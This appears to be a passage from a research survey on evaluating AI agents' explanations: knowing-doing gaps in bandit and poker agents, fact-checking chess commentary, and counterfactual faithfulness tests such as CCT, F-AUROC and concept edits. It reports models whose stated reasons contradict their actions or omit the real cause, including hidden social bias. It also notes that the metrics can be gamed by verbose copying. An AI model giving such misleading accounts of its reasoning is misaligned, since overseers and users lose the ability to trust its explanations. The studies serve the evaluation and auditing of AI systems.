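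The sample summary in the 2025 paper has similar errors. It gives the number of episodes as 70, but the log had 50 episodes, and 70 was the maximum number of steps. It also includes a recommendation to widen the agent's field of vision, on the grounds that the agent has to move closer to distant objects to detect them. The paper describes this agent as able to see every square in front of it. The prompt probably encouraged this mistake, because it asked the model to work out the agent's field of vision and mentioned that the agent might see only part of the grid.

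In the user study, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent and then compared the text summary with highlight clips. They rated the text higher on all eight questions, and 75.5 percent preferred it. Watching the video first may explain some of this preference, since clips may add little for people who have just seen a long video. The participants then received either text or clips and were asked which of three agents the summary described. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, which saw only a 3-by-3 area, the text group was nevertheless significantly more confident.

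One participant had wondered why the agent sometimes turned at random corners and wrote that "the summary explains why". But the language model was given only descriptions of what the agent saw and did, so its reason for the turns was a guess. Text summaries are convenient for describing what an agent usually does, but a summary's agreement with experts who watched the same behaviour cannot confirm its claims about why the agent behaves that way.

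### When a language-model agent's reasons and moves disagree

An agent that is itself a language model can write its reasons before it acts, so an evaluator can compare the two directly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, did this with Gemma2 27B, an open model from 2024. The agent repeatedly chose one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. The researchers instructed it to follow the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which gives each button the value

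average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term favours buttons the agent has tried only a few times, and it is infinite for buttons it has never tried. The agent had to calculate the values and press the button with the highest one.

The calculation identified the right button 87 percent of the time. In those cases, the agent pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 percent instead of 58). Schmied and colleagues call this mismatch between calculation and action a knowing-doing gap.

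In the paper's sample response, the model gives blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity, with a note that it will explore those later. It then writes that green has the highest value, and presses green. This conclusion contradicts the calculation, since infinity is higher than 1.47, but it matches the action, so a reader who skipped the numbers would see a consistent explanation.

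*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured these two steps separately in poker. Language-model agents wrote out their reasoning, stated a decision on a labelled line and then acted. The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used a simple program to find the decision in the free text, the apparent rate was 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Gemini. The program often picked the wrong phrase from sentences that weighed several options, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". Anyone who reports how often an agent contradicts itself should therefore state how they identified the decision.

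To test the earlier step, Wang had the agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify paying to stay in the hand, the rule they were applying, and their decision. In one case, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42 percent and the minimum at 16.7 percent. Its stated rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the minimum by more than 5 points, but it called, giving the hand's "marginal strength" as the reason.

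Misapplied rules of this kind made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. In 99.5 percent of Haiku's 218 cases, the decision was too cautious. Poor arithmetic should have produced mistakes in both directions, so something other than the stated rule was making the decisions more cautious. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without qualifications, cut such cases from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. A builder can catch them with a program that computes the decision implied by the agent's own figures and rule, then flags any actual decision that differs.

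In an earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini scored 20 pieces of reasoning per model from 0 to 2 for agreement with the action. Averages ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, to 1.88 for o4-mini. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B produced reasoning that a three and a ten were a weak hand and that folding was best, but then raised. The scores do not separate a bad inference from a failure to carry out a decision. The judge also had to find the decision in free text, and Wang's results show that this step is easy to get wrong.

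These are mostly small or older models, and the gap seems to shrink in models trained to reason at length. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often models correctly judge that they need an external tool but fail to use it with how often they make the opposite error. The difference was 42.58 points for the standard Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for its reasoning version. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the gap between GPT-5.4 mini's beliefs about a game and its play largely closed when there were two possible actions, but reopened when there were three.

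An agent's moves could agree perfectly with its stated reasons without depending on them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in grid worlds by inserting the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and forcing the agent to act. The action followed the inserted reasoning, so the text influences what these agents do. But when the researchers tracked the agents' beliefs during reasoning, changes in individual beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the preferred action. An explanation that attributes a move to one particular belief could therefore be wrong even when the reasoning as a whole determined the move.

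## Explaining chess moves and checking each claim

Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions and choose moves, play far better than any person but don't explain their moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest, searches millions of positions per second and outputs a move, a score and the continuation it expects. Human players have written a great deal about why moves are good or bad, so a text generator has plenty to learn from. A program can also check many of the claims in such text, for instance that a move is legal or that a queen attacks a bishop. These checks are useful because there is little evidence that readers notice false statements in an agent's explanations unaided.

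### Learning from players' comments

The first large corpus came from an online forum whose members annotate their own games. For *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (2018), Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues collected 298,008 pairs of moves and comments from 11,578 games and sorted the comments into six overlapping categories. About 31 percent describe the move, and about as many give its purpose or a plan. Others judge the move's quality, compare it with alternatives, discuss the state of the game or make general remarks. The researchers trained generators only for descriptions, judgements of quality and comparisons. They left out the other categories, including the comments that explain why a player made a move, because these varied too much.

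In their human evaluation, annotators judged 70.4 percent of the players' own descriptions to be correct for the move, compared with 67.6 percent for the best neural generator and 91.5 percent for hand-written templates. Players often mentioned things about the game beyond the move, which lowered their score. Templates had an advantage because they said very little, which is a problem with any score that measures only correctness.

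Later systems relied more on engines. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) trained a neural engine and the comment generators together. In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), Lee, Wu and colleagues kept the two separate. They tagged forum comments with the quality of the move and any alternative suggested, then trained a generator to write comments that fit the tags. For a new move, the tags came from Leela Chess Zero, a very strong open-source neural engine, so the generator could express the engine's verdict even though it had been trained on amateurs' comments.

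Crowd workers preferred these comments to those of the 2018 system at least 72 percent of the time. But when the comments only described the move, workers preferred them to those of a generator with no information about the board or the move just 55 percent of the time. Such preferences are therefore a poor test of whether a comment is true.

### Reading concepts from an engine

A tag such as "good move" rates the move but gives the generator no reason for the rating. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) supplies reasons in the form of concepts that players already use, such as king safety (how exposed the king is to attack) and passed pawns (pawns that no opposing pawn can stop). The 21 concepts come from Stockfish 8, an older engine that calculates a separate score for each.

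For each concept, the researchers had Stockfish 8 score 200,000 positions and kept the top and bottom 5 percent. They ran these positions through Leela and recorded the vector h(s) at the last layer before the network's outputs, where s is the position. A linear classifier then learned to separate the high-scoring positions from the low-scoring ones. Its weights w_c measure how strongly concept c is present in any position. When a move changes position s into s′, the concept score changes by

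Δ_c = w_c · h(s′) − w_c · h(s)

The system ranks the concepts by how much the move affects them. It then gives the top ones to a language model, GPT-4o, along with the engine's evaluation, worked examples and a list of attacks on opposing pieces. The classifiers were right for 91 percent of test positions on average, but the test data left out the middle 90 percent of positions, where a concept is hardest to judge.

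One example shows what each addition changes. Black moves the queen to d3. The player commented that exchanging rooks would give more chances to attack the king. The 2018 system produced "Black moves his queen to a safe square." Without help, GPT-4o wrote that the move maintains pressure and, falsely, that it avoids exchanges. Given the engine's evaluation and expected reply, it wrote more specifically that the queen attacks the rook on f1 and threatens to take it with check, but this threat is also wrong. When the concepts "pawns", "Black's passed pawns" and "White's king safety" were added, it wrote that the queen supports the passed pawn on c3 and prepares its advance. Kim and colleagues mark no error in this version, but its other sentence, about keeping up the pressure and the initiative, would fit many moves.

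Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum player | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 2018 system | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

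The concept version was about as correct as the players' comments and covered more. Its rate of references to illegal moves or missing pieces was 0.20, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o alone, though the list of attacks may account for some of the difference. The rate of wrong evaluations of the move or the position hardly changed, even when the prompt included the right evaluation. It was 0.32 for GPT-4o alone, 0.30 with the engine's evaluation, and 0.34 with both the engine's evaluation and the concepts.

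### Splitting a comment into claims

An overall correctness rating doesn't show which statements in an explanation are wrong. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) check each statement separately in *Hallucinations on the Board*. They asked six language models to explain the move in each of 325 position-move pairs to a club-level player. Of these, 75 came from a textbook and 50 from notes on tournament games. The other 200 came from 100 positions where people are likely to go wrong, each paired once with the engine's best move and once with a predicted human error.

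The check has three steps:

1. A language model splits the comment into claims, adding to each the moves that lead to the position it is about, and splits each claim into parts that can be checked separately.
2. A judge, GPT-5.4, checks the parts with more than 15 tools. Some list the legal moves or the squares a piece attacks, others play out a line of moves, and others ask Stockfish for an evaluation.
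3. The claim counts as correct only if all its parts are true.

An explanation might claim that Qe4 centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to enter Black's position along the e-file. The first part is true, but the claim fails because the queen on e4 doesn't attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

The score excludes strategic claims that no tool can settle. The judge also has instructions to read informal language generously. For example, a "threat" or a "plan" passes if the move would be legal, even if weak.

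For the textbook and tournament positions, the judge also measures how many of the human expert's points the comment covers. This catches comments that are true but leave out the important points. In one position, Black gives check with Qh4+. The expert notes that the check drives the king to g1, after which a rook capture on g2 wins White's queen. One generated comment made defensible claims about Black's attack and correctly called the move strong, but it never mentioned the rook capture and scored zero for coverage.

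### Scoring the verdict on the move

A comment should also make clear whether the move was good. Engines measure advantage in centipawns, where 100 centipawns are worth roughly one pawn. The same loss matters more in a close game than in one that is already won, so Hebbar and colleagues convert the engine's score c to an estimated chance of winning, using a formula from the chess site Lichess:

Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

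When a player's evaluation falls from 0 to −100 centipawns, their win percentage drops from 50 to about 41. A fall from +1,000 to +900 lowers it by only about one percentage point. A move counts as good if it loses at most 10 points compared with the engine's best move, as an inaccuracy if it loses between 10 and 20, as a mistake between 20 and 30, and as a blunder if it loses more than 30. These labels are lenient. In a level position, a move that gives away a pawn's worth of advantage still counts as good, and a move must lose about 230 centipawns to count as a mistake.

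The researchers excluded the 60 inaccuracies because human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, sometimes for sound practical reasons. A score that included them would partly measure agreement with an arbitrary cutoff. Excluding them also means the test doesn't cover small errors, which a learner might want explained too.

Of the remaining 265 moves, 224 were good and 41 were mistakes or blunders. A comment counts as correct if it criticises a bad move, or if it praises a good move or gives no verdict on it. A model that never criticised anything would therefore be right 84.5 percent of the time, so the researchers report an F1 score for finding bad moves, on which such a model would score zero.

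### How often the models were wrong

Four of the models wrote comments both with and without the chess tools. In the table, the error rate is the percentage of the claims' checkable parts that were false, and coverage is the percentage of the experts' points that the comments included.

| Model | Error rate: no tools | Error rate: tools | Coverage: no tools | Coverage: tools | Bad-move F1: no tools | Bad-move F1: tools |
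|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 6.7 | 58.2 | 48.2 | 25.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 13.4 | 45.3 | 58.3 | 22.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 9.2 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 | 14.6 | 30.1 | 53.2 | 23.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1 | – | 16.0 | – | 40.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | – | 13.9 | – | 27.6 | – |

Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, of which only 5 were bad. A random choice of 39 moves would have included about 6 bad ones. With tools, it found all 41 bad moves and wrongly criticised only 2 good ones. But the tools include Stockfish's evaluation of the move, so this shows that the model can report an engine's evaluation, not that it judges chess better.

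Tools helped less with whole claims, which count as wrong if any part is false. The proportion of GPT-5.4's claims that were entirely correct rose only from 53.9 to 59.4 percent. Gemini's coverage and F1 were lower with tools because it used up its allowance of tool calls and wrote no comment for 29.8 percent of the positions.

The type of error depended on the model. The two Qwen models, the smallest tested, often put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly avoided these errors but lost track of the position after several moves. With tools, most remaining errors were tactical, such as overlooking a defence or calling a reply forced when it wasn't.

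Training can also reduce errors. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 5,000 comments derived from human annotations and checked its claims in much the same way. They described the board either in FEN, a compact one-line notation, or as a text diagram with one character per square. Before training, the model could work out the position after a move 47.4 percent of the time from a diagram but only 3.9 percent from FEN. The models in the larger evaluation received FEN, so the notation may account for some of their errors, at least among the smaller models.

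Training on comments lowered the error rate from 61.5 to 39.0 percent with FEN and from 56.6 to 32.2 percent with diagrams. The researchers also tried training the model to find the best move, name a legal move and predict the next position before training it on comments. When both stages used the same board format, the error rates fell further, to 23.2 percent with FEN and 27.9 percent with diagrams. With only 50 test examples, the difference between these last two figures is too small to show which format is better.

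The model made fewer errors about where pieces stood and what they threatened. But after the extra training with diagrams, it produced more illegal lines of play than the untrained model, apparently because its comments covered moves further ahead. A builder can easily catch illegal lines by using a program to play through each one before showing the comment to anyone.

### What the judges miss

In 2024, Kim and colleagues also introduced GCC-Eval, a language-model judge that is given the engine's evaluation and rates a comment's relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Hebbar and colleagues applied it to 1,948 comments, including 451 in which at least half of the checkable parts were false. A third of those 451 scored at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. Among the comments GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, 96.9 percent of those in this group scored that high, the same percentage as for all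 its comments. GCC-Eval has no criterion for correctness, so these scores partly reflect what it was built to measure. But a builder who used its ratings to judge quality would not learn which comments were false.

The claim-by-claim judge is better but also makes errors. Four strong club players reviewed 50 of its decisions. Depending on the player, they agreed with 83 to 94 percent of its rejections but only 14 to 57 percent of its acceptances, although the sample contained just 15 accepted claims and the researchers counted "mostly correct" ratings as incorrect. On 29 claims that all four players confidently considered wrong, the judge missed 21 percent, compared with 48 percent when it had no tools.

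The tools are reliable, but the language model acting as judge still has to choose among them and interpret the results. In one case, the claim was that White cannot prevent a knight from reaching b4. The judge rejected the claim even though it had found that the knight could still go there after several White replies, which supports the claim. When Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as judge instead, it ranked three models in the same order but gave different error rates, such as 3.2 percent instead of 7.5 percent for Gemini's own comments. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than as exact measurements.

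### Is it true, does the engine agree, and is it the engine's reason?

Suppose Stockfish plays Qe4 because the move wins a rook several moves later, and a comment reads, "Qe4 is a strong move that centralises the queen." The comment is true of the position, since the queen does stand in the centre, and it matches the engine's evaluation of the move. But it doesn't explain why Stockfish chose the move. If Qe4 didn't win the rook, it would still centralise the queen, but Stockfish might have played something else.

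Claim-by-claim checking answers the first question and the F1 score for bad moves answers the second, but neither tests the third. When splitting comments, the model is instructed to drop claims about what a player intended, and a stated plan passes if it is legal, even if it didn't influence the choice of move. This is reasonable for a teaching tool, but not enough for a developer who wants to know why an engine blundered.

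The concept scores from 2024 come closer to the engine's reasons because they use Leela's internal vectors. However, the labels came from a different engine, and a classifier can find a concept in a vector even if the network doesn't use that concept. The researchers measured only how well the classifiers recognised the concepts. To show that king safety influenced a move, they would have to change the vector in the direction of that concept and see whether Leela chose a different move.

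A claim can also be true but irrelevant to why a move is better. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests for this by turning each reason into a small program that returns true or false for any position. A good reason should be true in new positions that follow from the better move, and false in positions that follow from a worse move or a later mistake. "Black has a pawn on d6" may fit the first few examples but fail this test. A reason's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups of positions.

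With the language model Fable 5, concept-guided comments scored 0.051 and reasons from a simple prompt scored 0.031. The researchers' method, which first searches 200,000 positions for features that are more common when a player is winning, scored 0.296. Some of the concept-guided comments may have lost points in the translation into code. Titled players preferred the new method's explanations to those from the simple prompt in 59.9 percent of choices, but the 95 percent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9, includes an even split. The score measures how well a reason matches the engine's evaluations of many positions, which is a stricter version of the second question. Press and Golubev state that it does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

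Giving a language model direct access to an engine's internal vectors doesn't settle the third question either. QUEEN, the model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), reads Leela's vectors layer by layer while it writes, and plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose Leela's move only 46.2 percent of the time, so its text can't be an account of Leela's choices. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's move and justify it, but QUEEN could still choose its own move and then justify that. In their sample explanation, the best move appears before any of the reasons for it.

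## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Checking a chess comment against the board doesn't show whether it gives the engine's reason for the move. To find out what a decision depends on, an evaluator has to change something and see whether the decision changes. The input is the easiest thing to change because changing it requires no access to the model's internals.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into a test for free-text explanations. In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts neutral and explains that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis changes the prediction to contradiction, which makes sense because the suit is black. But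 the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the prediction.

The counterfactual test has three steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record its label.
2. Search for a word or short phrase that changes the label when inserted into the input.
3. Check whether the explanation of the new label contains any of the inserted words.

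Atanasova and colleagues used two methods to find words to insert. One put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The other used an editor, a second language model trained to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. Both methods tried four positions per input and four candidates per position.

The researchers tested T5-base, a small language model, after training it on three corpora of human explanations in each of the four arrangements (joint or separate models, with or without the label available when generating the explanation). The two search methods together found insertions that changed the label but were not mentioned in the explanation. They found such insertions for 31 to 37 percent of e-SNLI test items, 43 to 52 percent of ComVE items and 49 to 59 percent of CoS-E items. No arrangement was consistently the most faithful.

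These figures are the share of items for which the search found at least one unmentioned insertion, not overall rates of unfaithfulness. A longer search can therefore only raise them. In the setup that reached 59 percent, the search changed the answer for about 67 percent of the items and found an unmentioned insertion for about 88 percent of those. The other third of the items could not be tested because the search never changed the answer. A low figure can therefore mean either that the explanations are faithful or that the search was poor.

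Many of the inserted words are also unnatural. One random insertion turned a drummer into a "semi-formal drummer", which changed the label from entailment to neutral. In 10 of 12 comparisons, explanations left out the random words more often than the editor's words. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because the random words are rare in the training data. Some failures may therefore show only that a model avoids writing unusual words.

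A harder objection is that an insertion can shift the model's attention to another part of the input. Perhaps "blue" made the model give more weight to "tall". The explanation about height would then accurately describe what the model relied on but omit what caused the shift. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect it to be rare. They argue that an explanation should still mention the edit, because the prediction changed when they made it. This is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know what a decision is sensitive to, but a failed test then shows an omission without proving that the stated reason is false.

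In some cases there may be no sensible reason to give. For a premise about two women, the editor changed "Three women are at a bar" to "Three women are together at a bar", and the label changed from contradiction to entailment. The explanation was "Two women are three women." A faithful explanation would have to say that adding "together" changed the classifier's prediction. Few people would write such an explanation, and a generator trained on human explanations is unlikely to produce one.

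The automatic check looks for the inserted word itself, so it can miss synonyms. One of the researchers read 800 explanations to check for this and found no paraphrases. That result applies to small models trained on short human explanations, and today's models vary their wording much more. The check can also be too lenient, because an explanation passes even if it mentions the word only to call it irrelevant.

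### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

In their other test, Atanasova and colleagues build a new input from the reasons stated in the explanation and run the model on it. If those are the model's real reasons, they should be enough on their own to produce the same prediction.

Most e-SNLI explanations follow a template, so the test can build a new input from the explanation. In one example, the premise is that people are standing outside a building and talking, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model predicts neutral, with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Here, the new premise is "People are talking" and the new hypothesis is "They are having a chat". The model labels this pair entailment, which contradicts its explanation.

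In ComVE, the model has to pick the nonsensical sentence out of two. The test replaces the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. One model correctly picked "Monkeys have long necks" as nonsensical and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." Given those two sentences, it picked "Monkeys have short necks" as nonsensical.

According to the paper's table, this test revealed unfaithful explanations for 7.7 to 9.7 percent of e-SNLI items, depending on the arrangement, and 22.7 to 40.3 percent of ComVE items. The paper's text, however, gives a maximum of 14 percent for e-SNLI. The e-SNLI figures look low partly because the researchers could build a new input for only 39 to 45 percent of the items. Among those items, the failure rate was 17 to 24 percent. The researchers found no rule for building new inputs for CoS-E.

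Rebuilding the input can also change its style. The model has learned to compare ordinary statements, and an explanation may differ from these in length and form, so a changed prediction could be due to style. The test is most convincing when the rebuilt input looks like a normal one, as in the monkeys example.

### Why copying the input passes

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues pointed out that a model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Such an explanation always contains the inserted word but doesn't show which words influenced the decision. Explanations are informative only if they mention influential words more often than words without influence.

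In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) call a metric α-gameable if a model can score α even though its mentions of inserted words are statistically independent of the words' effect. On the counterfactual test, a classifier that picks labels at random, paired with an explainer that copies the input, gets the maximum score of 1. The explanations mention every insertion that changes the label, but they carry no information about the decisions.

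Siegel and colleagues tested the Llama 2 models on ECQA, where the models imitated the dataset's long human explanations. The models' explanations left out 24 to 32 percent of the insertions that changed the label, the best result on any dataset tested. But the models mentioned most insertions whether or not they had an effect, often because they repeated large parts of the question.

The counterfactual test also treats influence as all or nothing. An insertion that moves the probability of a label from 49 to 51 percent may count as influential, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent does not.

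### Correlating influence with mention

The correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024, deals with both problems. It measures the influence of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's label probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum is over all labels y. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to labels that had none before. In one example, the premise describes four horses pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B assigns a probability of 75.0 percent to neutral and 23.6 percent to contradiction. When "joyous" is inserted before "horses" in the premise, neutral falls to 4.9 percent and contradiction rises to 94.4 percent. The distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, is about 0.70. The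 new explanation, that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny, mentions the inserted word.

The evaluator repeats this for many insertions and calculates the Pearson correlation between influence and mention. Let m be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise, and let p be the proportion of insertions that get a mention. The covariance of m with the distance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average distance for mentioned and for unmentioned words. The standard deviation of m is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

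CCT = [(average TVD if mentioned − average TVD if not) / SD(TVD)] · √(p(1 − p))

The score is positive if the mentioned words had more influence on average than the unmentioned ones. An explainer that mentions words at random scores about zero, however many it mentions. One that copies the whole input leaves no unmentioned words to compare, so it cannot get a positive score.

The Llama 2 explanations that seemed good on ECQA scored only 0.04 to 0.08. Llama 2 70B scored 0.41 on e-SNLI when it predicted before explaining, although those explanations left out slightly more of the influential insertions than its explanations on ECQA did.

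The CCT needs the probability of every label, which many commercial models do not provide. The phi-CCT, from the 2025 paper, replaces the distance with whether the label changed. Both variables are then binary, so the Pearson correlation becomes the phi coefficient. Across all the settings in that study, phi-CCT scores accounted for 92 percent of the variance in CCT scores, while scores on the original test accounted for only 9 percent.

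Suppose an evaluator makes 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Label did not change | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The original test uses only the top row and gives 15/20, or 75 percent. This looks good, but the explanations also mention half of the words that did not change the label. Phi uses all four cells:

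φ = (15 · 40 − 5 · 40) / √(20 · 80 · 55 · 45) ≈ 0.20

So a mention tells a reader only a little about whether the word mattered.

### Allowing for long and short explanations

Phi also has a weakness, because it depends on the proportion of insertions that change the label. If the explainer in the example still mentioned 75 percent of the influential words and 50 percent of the others, but only 1.4 percent of the insertions changed the label, phi would fall from 0.20 to about 0.06. The 1.4 percent figure is from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, tested on ComVE. When influential words are this rare, unnecessary mentions lower phi far more than omissions do, so phi is biased towards short explanations.

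Siegel and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts inserted words into influential and not influential. Its true positive rate is the proportion of influential insertions it mentions, which is also the score on the original test. Its false positive rate is the proportion of the other insertions it mentions. Neither rate depends on how common influential insertions are.

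Researchers compute F-AUROC by asking a model for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and plotting, for each instruction, how often the explanations mention influential words against how often they mention other words. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if some instruction produces explanations that mention every influential word and no others.

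In the invented example, the true positive rate is 0.75 and the false positive rate is 0.5, which gives an area of 0.625. Suppose the same model, when asked to be concise, mentions 10 of the 20 influential words and 8 of the other 80. These explanations would score worse on the original test (50 percent instead of 75) but better on phi (0.42 instead of 0.20). F-AUROC combines both points into one score for the model, about 0.71. This score does not show which length is better, so a builder who can show only one explanation still has to decide whether omissions or irrelevant details do more harm.

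### Results for 75 models

The 2025 study covered 75 models from 13 families. Thirty-four were pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so they imitated the human explanations in the prompt. The other 41 were instruction-tuned, and Siegel and colleagues tested each with 20 combinations of explanation order, sample explanations and length instructions. They made 20,000 insertions per dataset. They then had a language model rate how natural the edited sentences were and kept the top 5 percent, after finding that many of the top 20 percent were still highly unnatural.

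Length accounted for much of the difference between the two types of model. The pretrained models' explanations were about as long as the human ones they imitated, so they were longer than the instruction-tuned models' explanations on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI and ComVE. On each dataset, the longer explanations mentioned more of both kinds of word. For a given model size, the two types often lie on the same curve of true and false positives, even though instruction tuning seems to help on one dataset and hurt on another when judged by phi alone.

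Larger models did better than this trade-off allows. Within each family, they had higher F-AUROC scores, and every metric rose with task accuracy. Studies that use other tests don't all find an advantage for larger models.

Siegel and colleagues interpret this rise cautiously because, on common-sense tasks, the most convincing reason is often the model's actual reason, so a model can score well by writing what a person would write. These datasets contain few cases where the two reasons differ, such as when the real reason is a prejudice, and auditors care most about those cases. Training models on these metrics would also be risky, since a bare list of the influential adjectives could score well without explaining anything.

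Single insertions miss some influences. If the input already contains one sufficient reason for a label, adding another will barely change the probabilities, even if the model would have relied on the added reason had it been the only one. The objection about shifted attention also remains. In one of the study's examples, an older man is sweeping the ground and another person enters a building. Describing the building as "greyish" moved Qwen2.5-72B from 99.8 percent neutral to 93.8 percent entailment on whether the man is outdoors. The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. It may have made this inference after the edit, but a reader could not have guessed from the explanation that the answer depended on "greyish". The researchers also considered using a language model to recognise synonyms and dismissive mentions, but early results suggested that this would introduce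 new errors.

### Changing a concept instead of a word

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know about concepts such as an applicant's age or a patient's symptoms, not about individual adjectives. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore edit whole concepts. The nursing example, in which GPT-3.5 preferred the woman even after the candidates' genders were swapped, comes from their paper.

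Their method uses a second language model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. A concept's causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after an edit, P′, and before it, P:

D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)]

The effect of editing a concept is zero if the answers stay the same and grows as they change more. The explanation-implied effect is the proportion of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in a question. Many questions have only a few concepts, so a statistical model pools information across questions.

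One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who volunteer at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always discussed the men's tasks, which had a causal effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. So the ambiguity it had cited did not fully explain why it declined to choose. They attribute the difference to safety training that makes models cautious when a question mentions social identity.

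GPT-3.5 showed this pattern less, but its explanations left out a social bias more often. Swapping the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was rich, made the model more than twice as likely to choose him, and its explanations never gave wealth as a reason. Yet it scored highest for faithfulness on the 30 social-bias questions, at 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. A model can therefore have a higher average score and still make a more harmful kind of omission. The 90 percent credible intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is uncertain.

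On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question was about the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects.

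Rewritten questions read more naturally than sentences with random adverbs, and the mention check can recognise paraphrases because it compares meaning. But the evaluator depends on a language model that sometimes makes mistakes when it edits or judges. The method also has trouble with correlated concepts, because the model being tested may infer a deleted fact from the rest of the text.

An evaluator can test only the concepts someone has thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for concepts too. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and suggests concepts that might affect decisions. For each concept, the system creates pairs of inputs, one with the concept made prominent and one with it removed, and runs the tested model on both. It then checks whether the decision changed more often in one direction than the other. Random changes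 should go equally often in each direction, so a significant imbalance shows that the concept has an effect. The system reports such a concept as an unverbalised bias if the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed.

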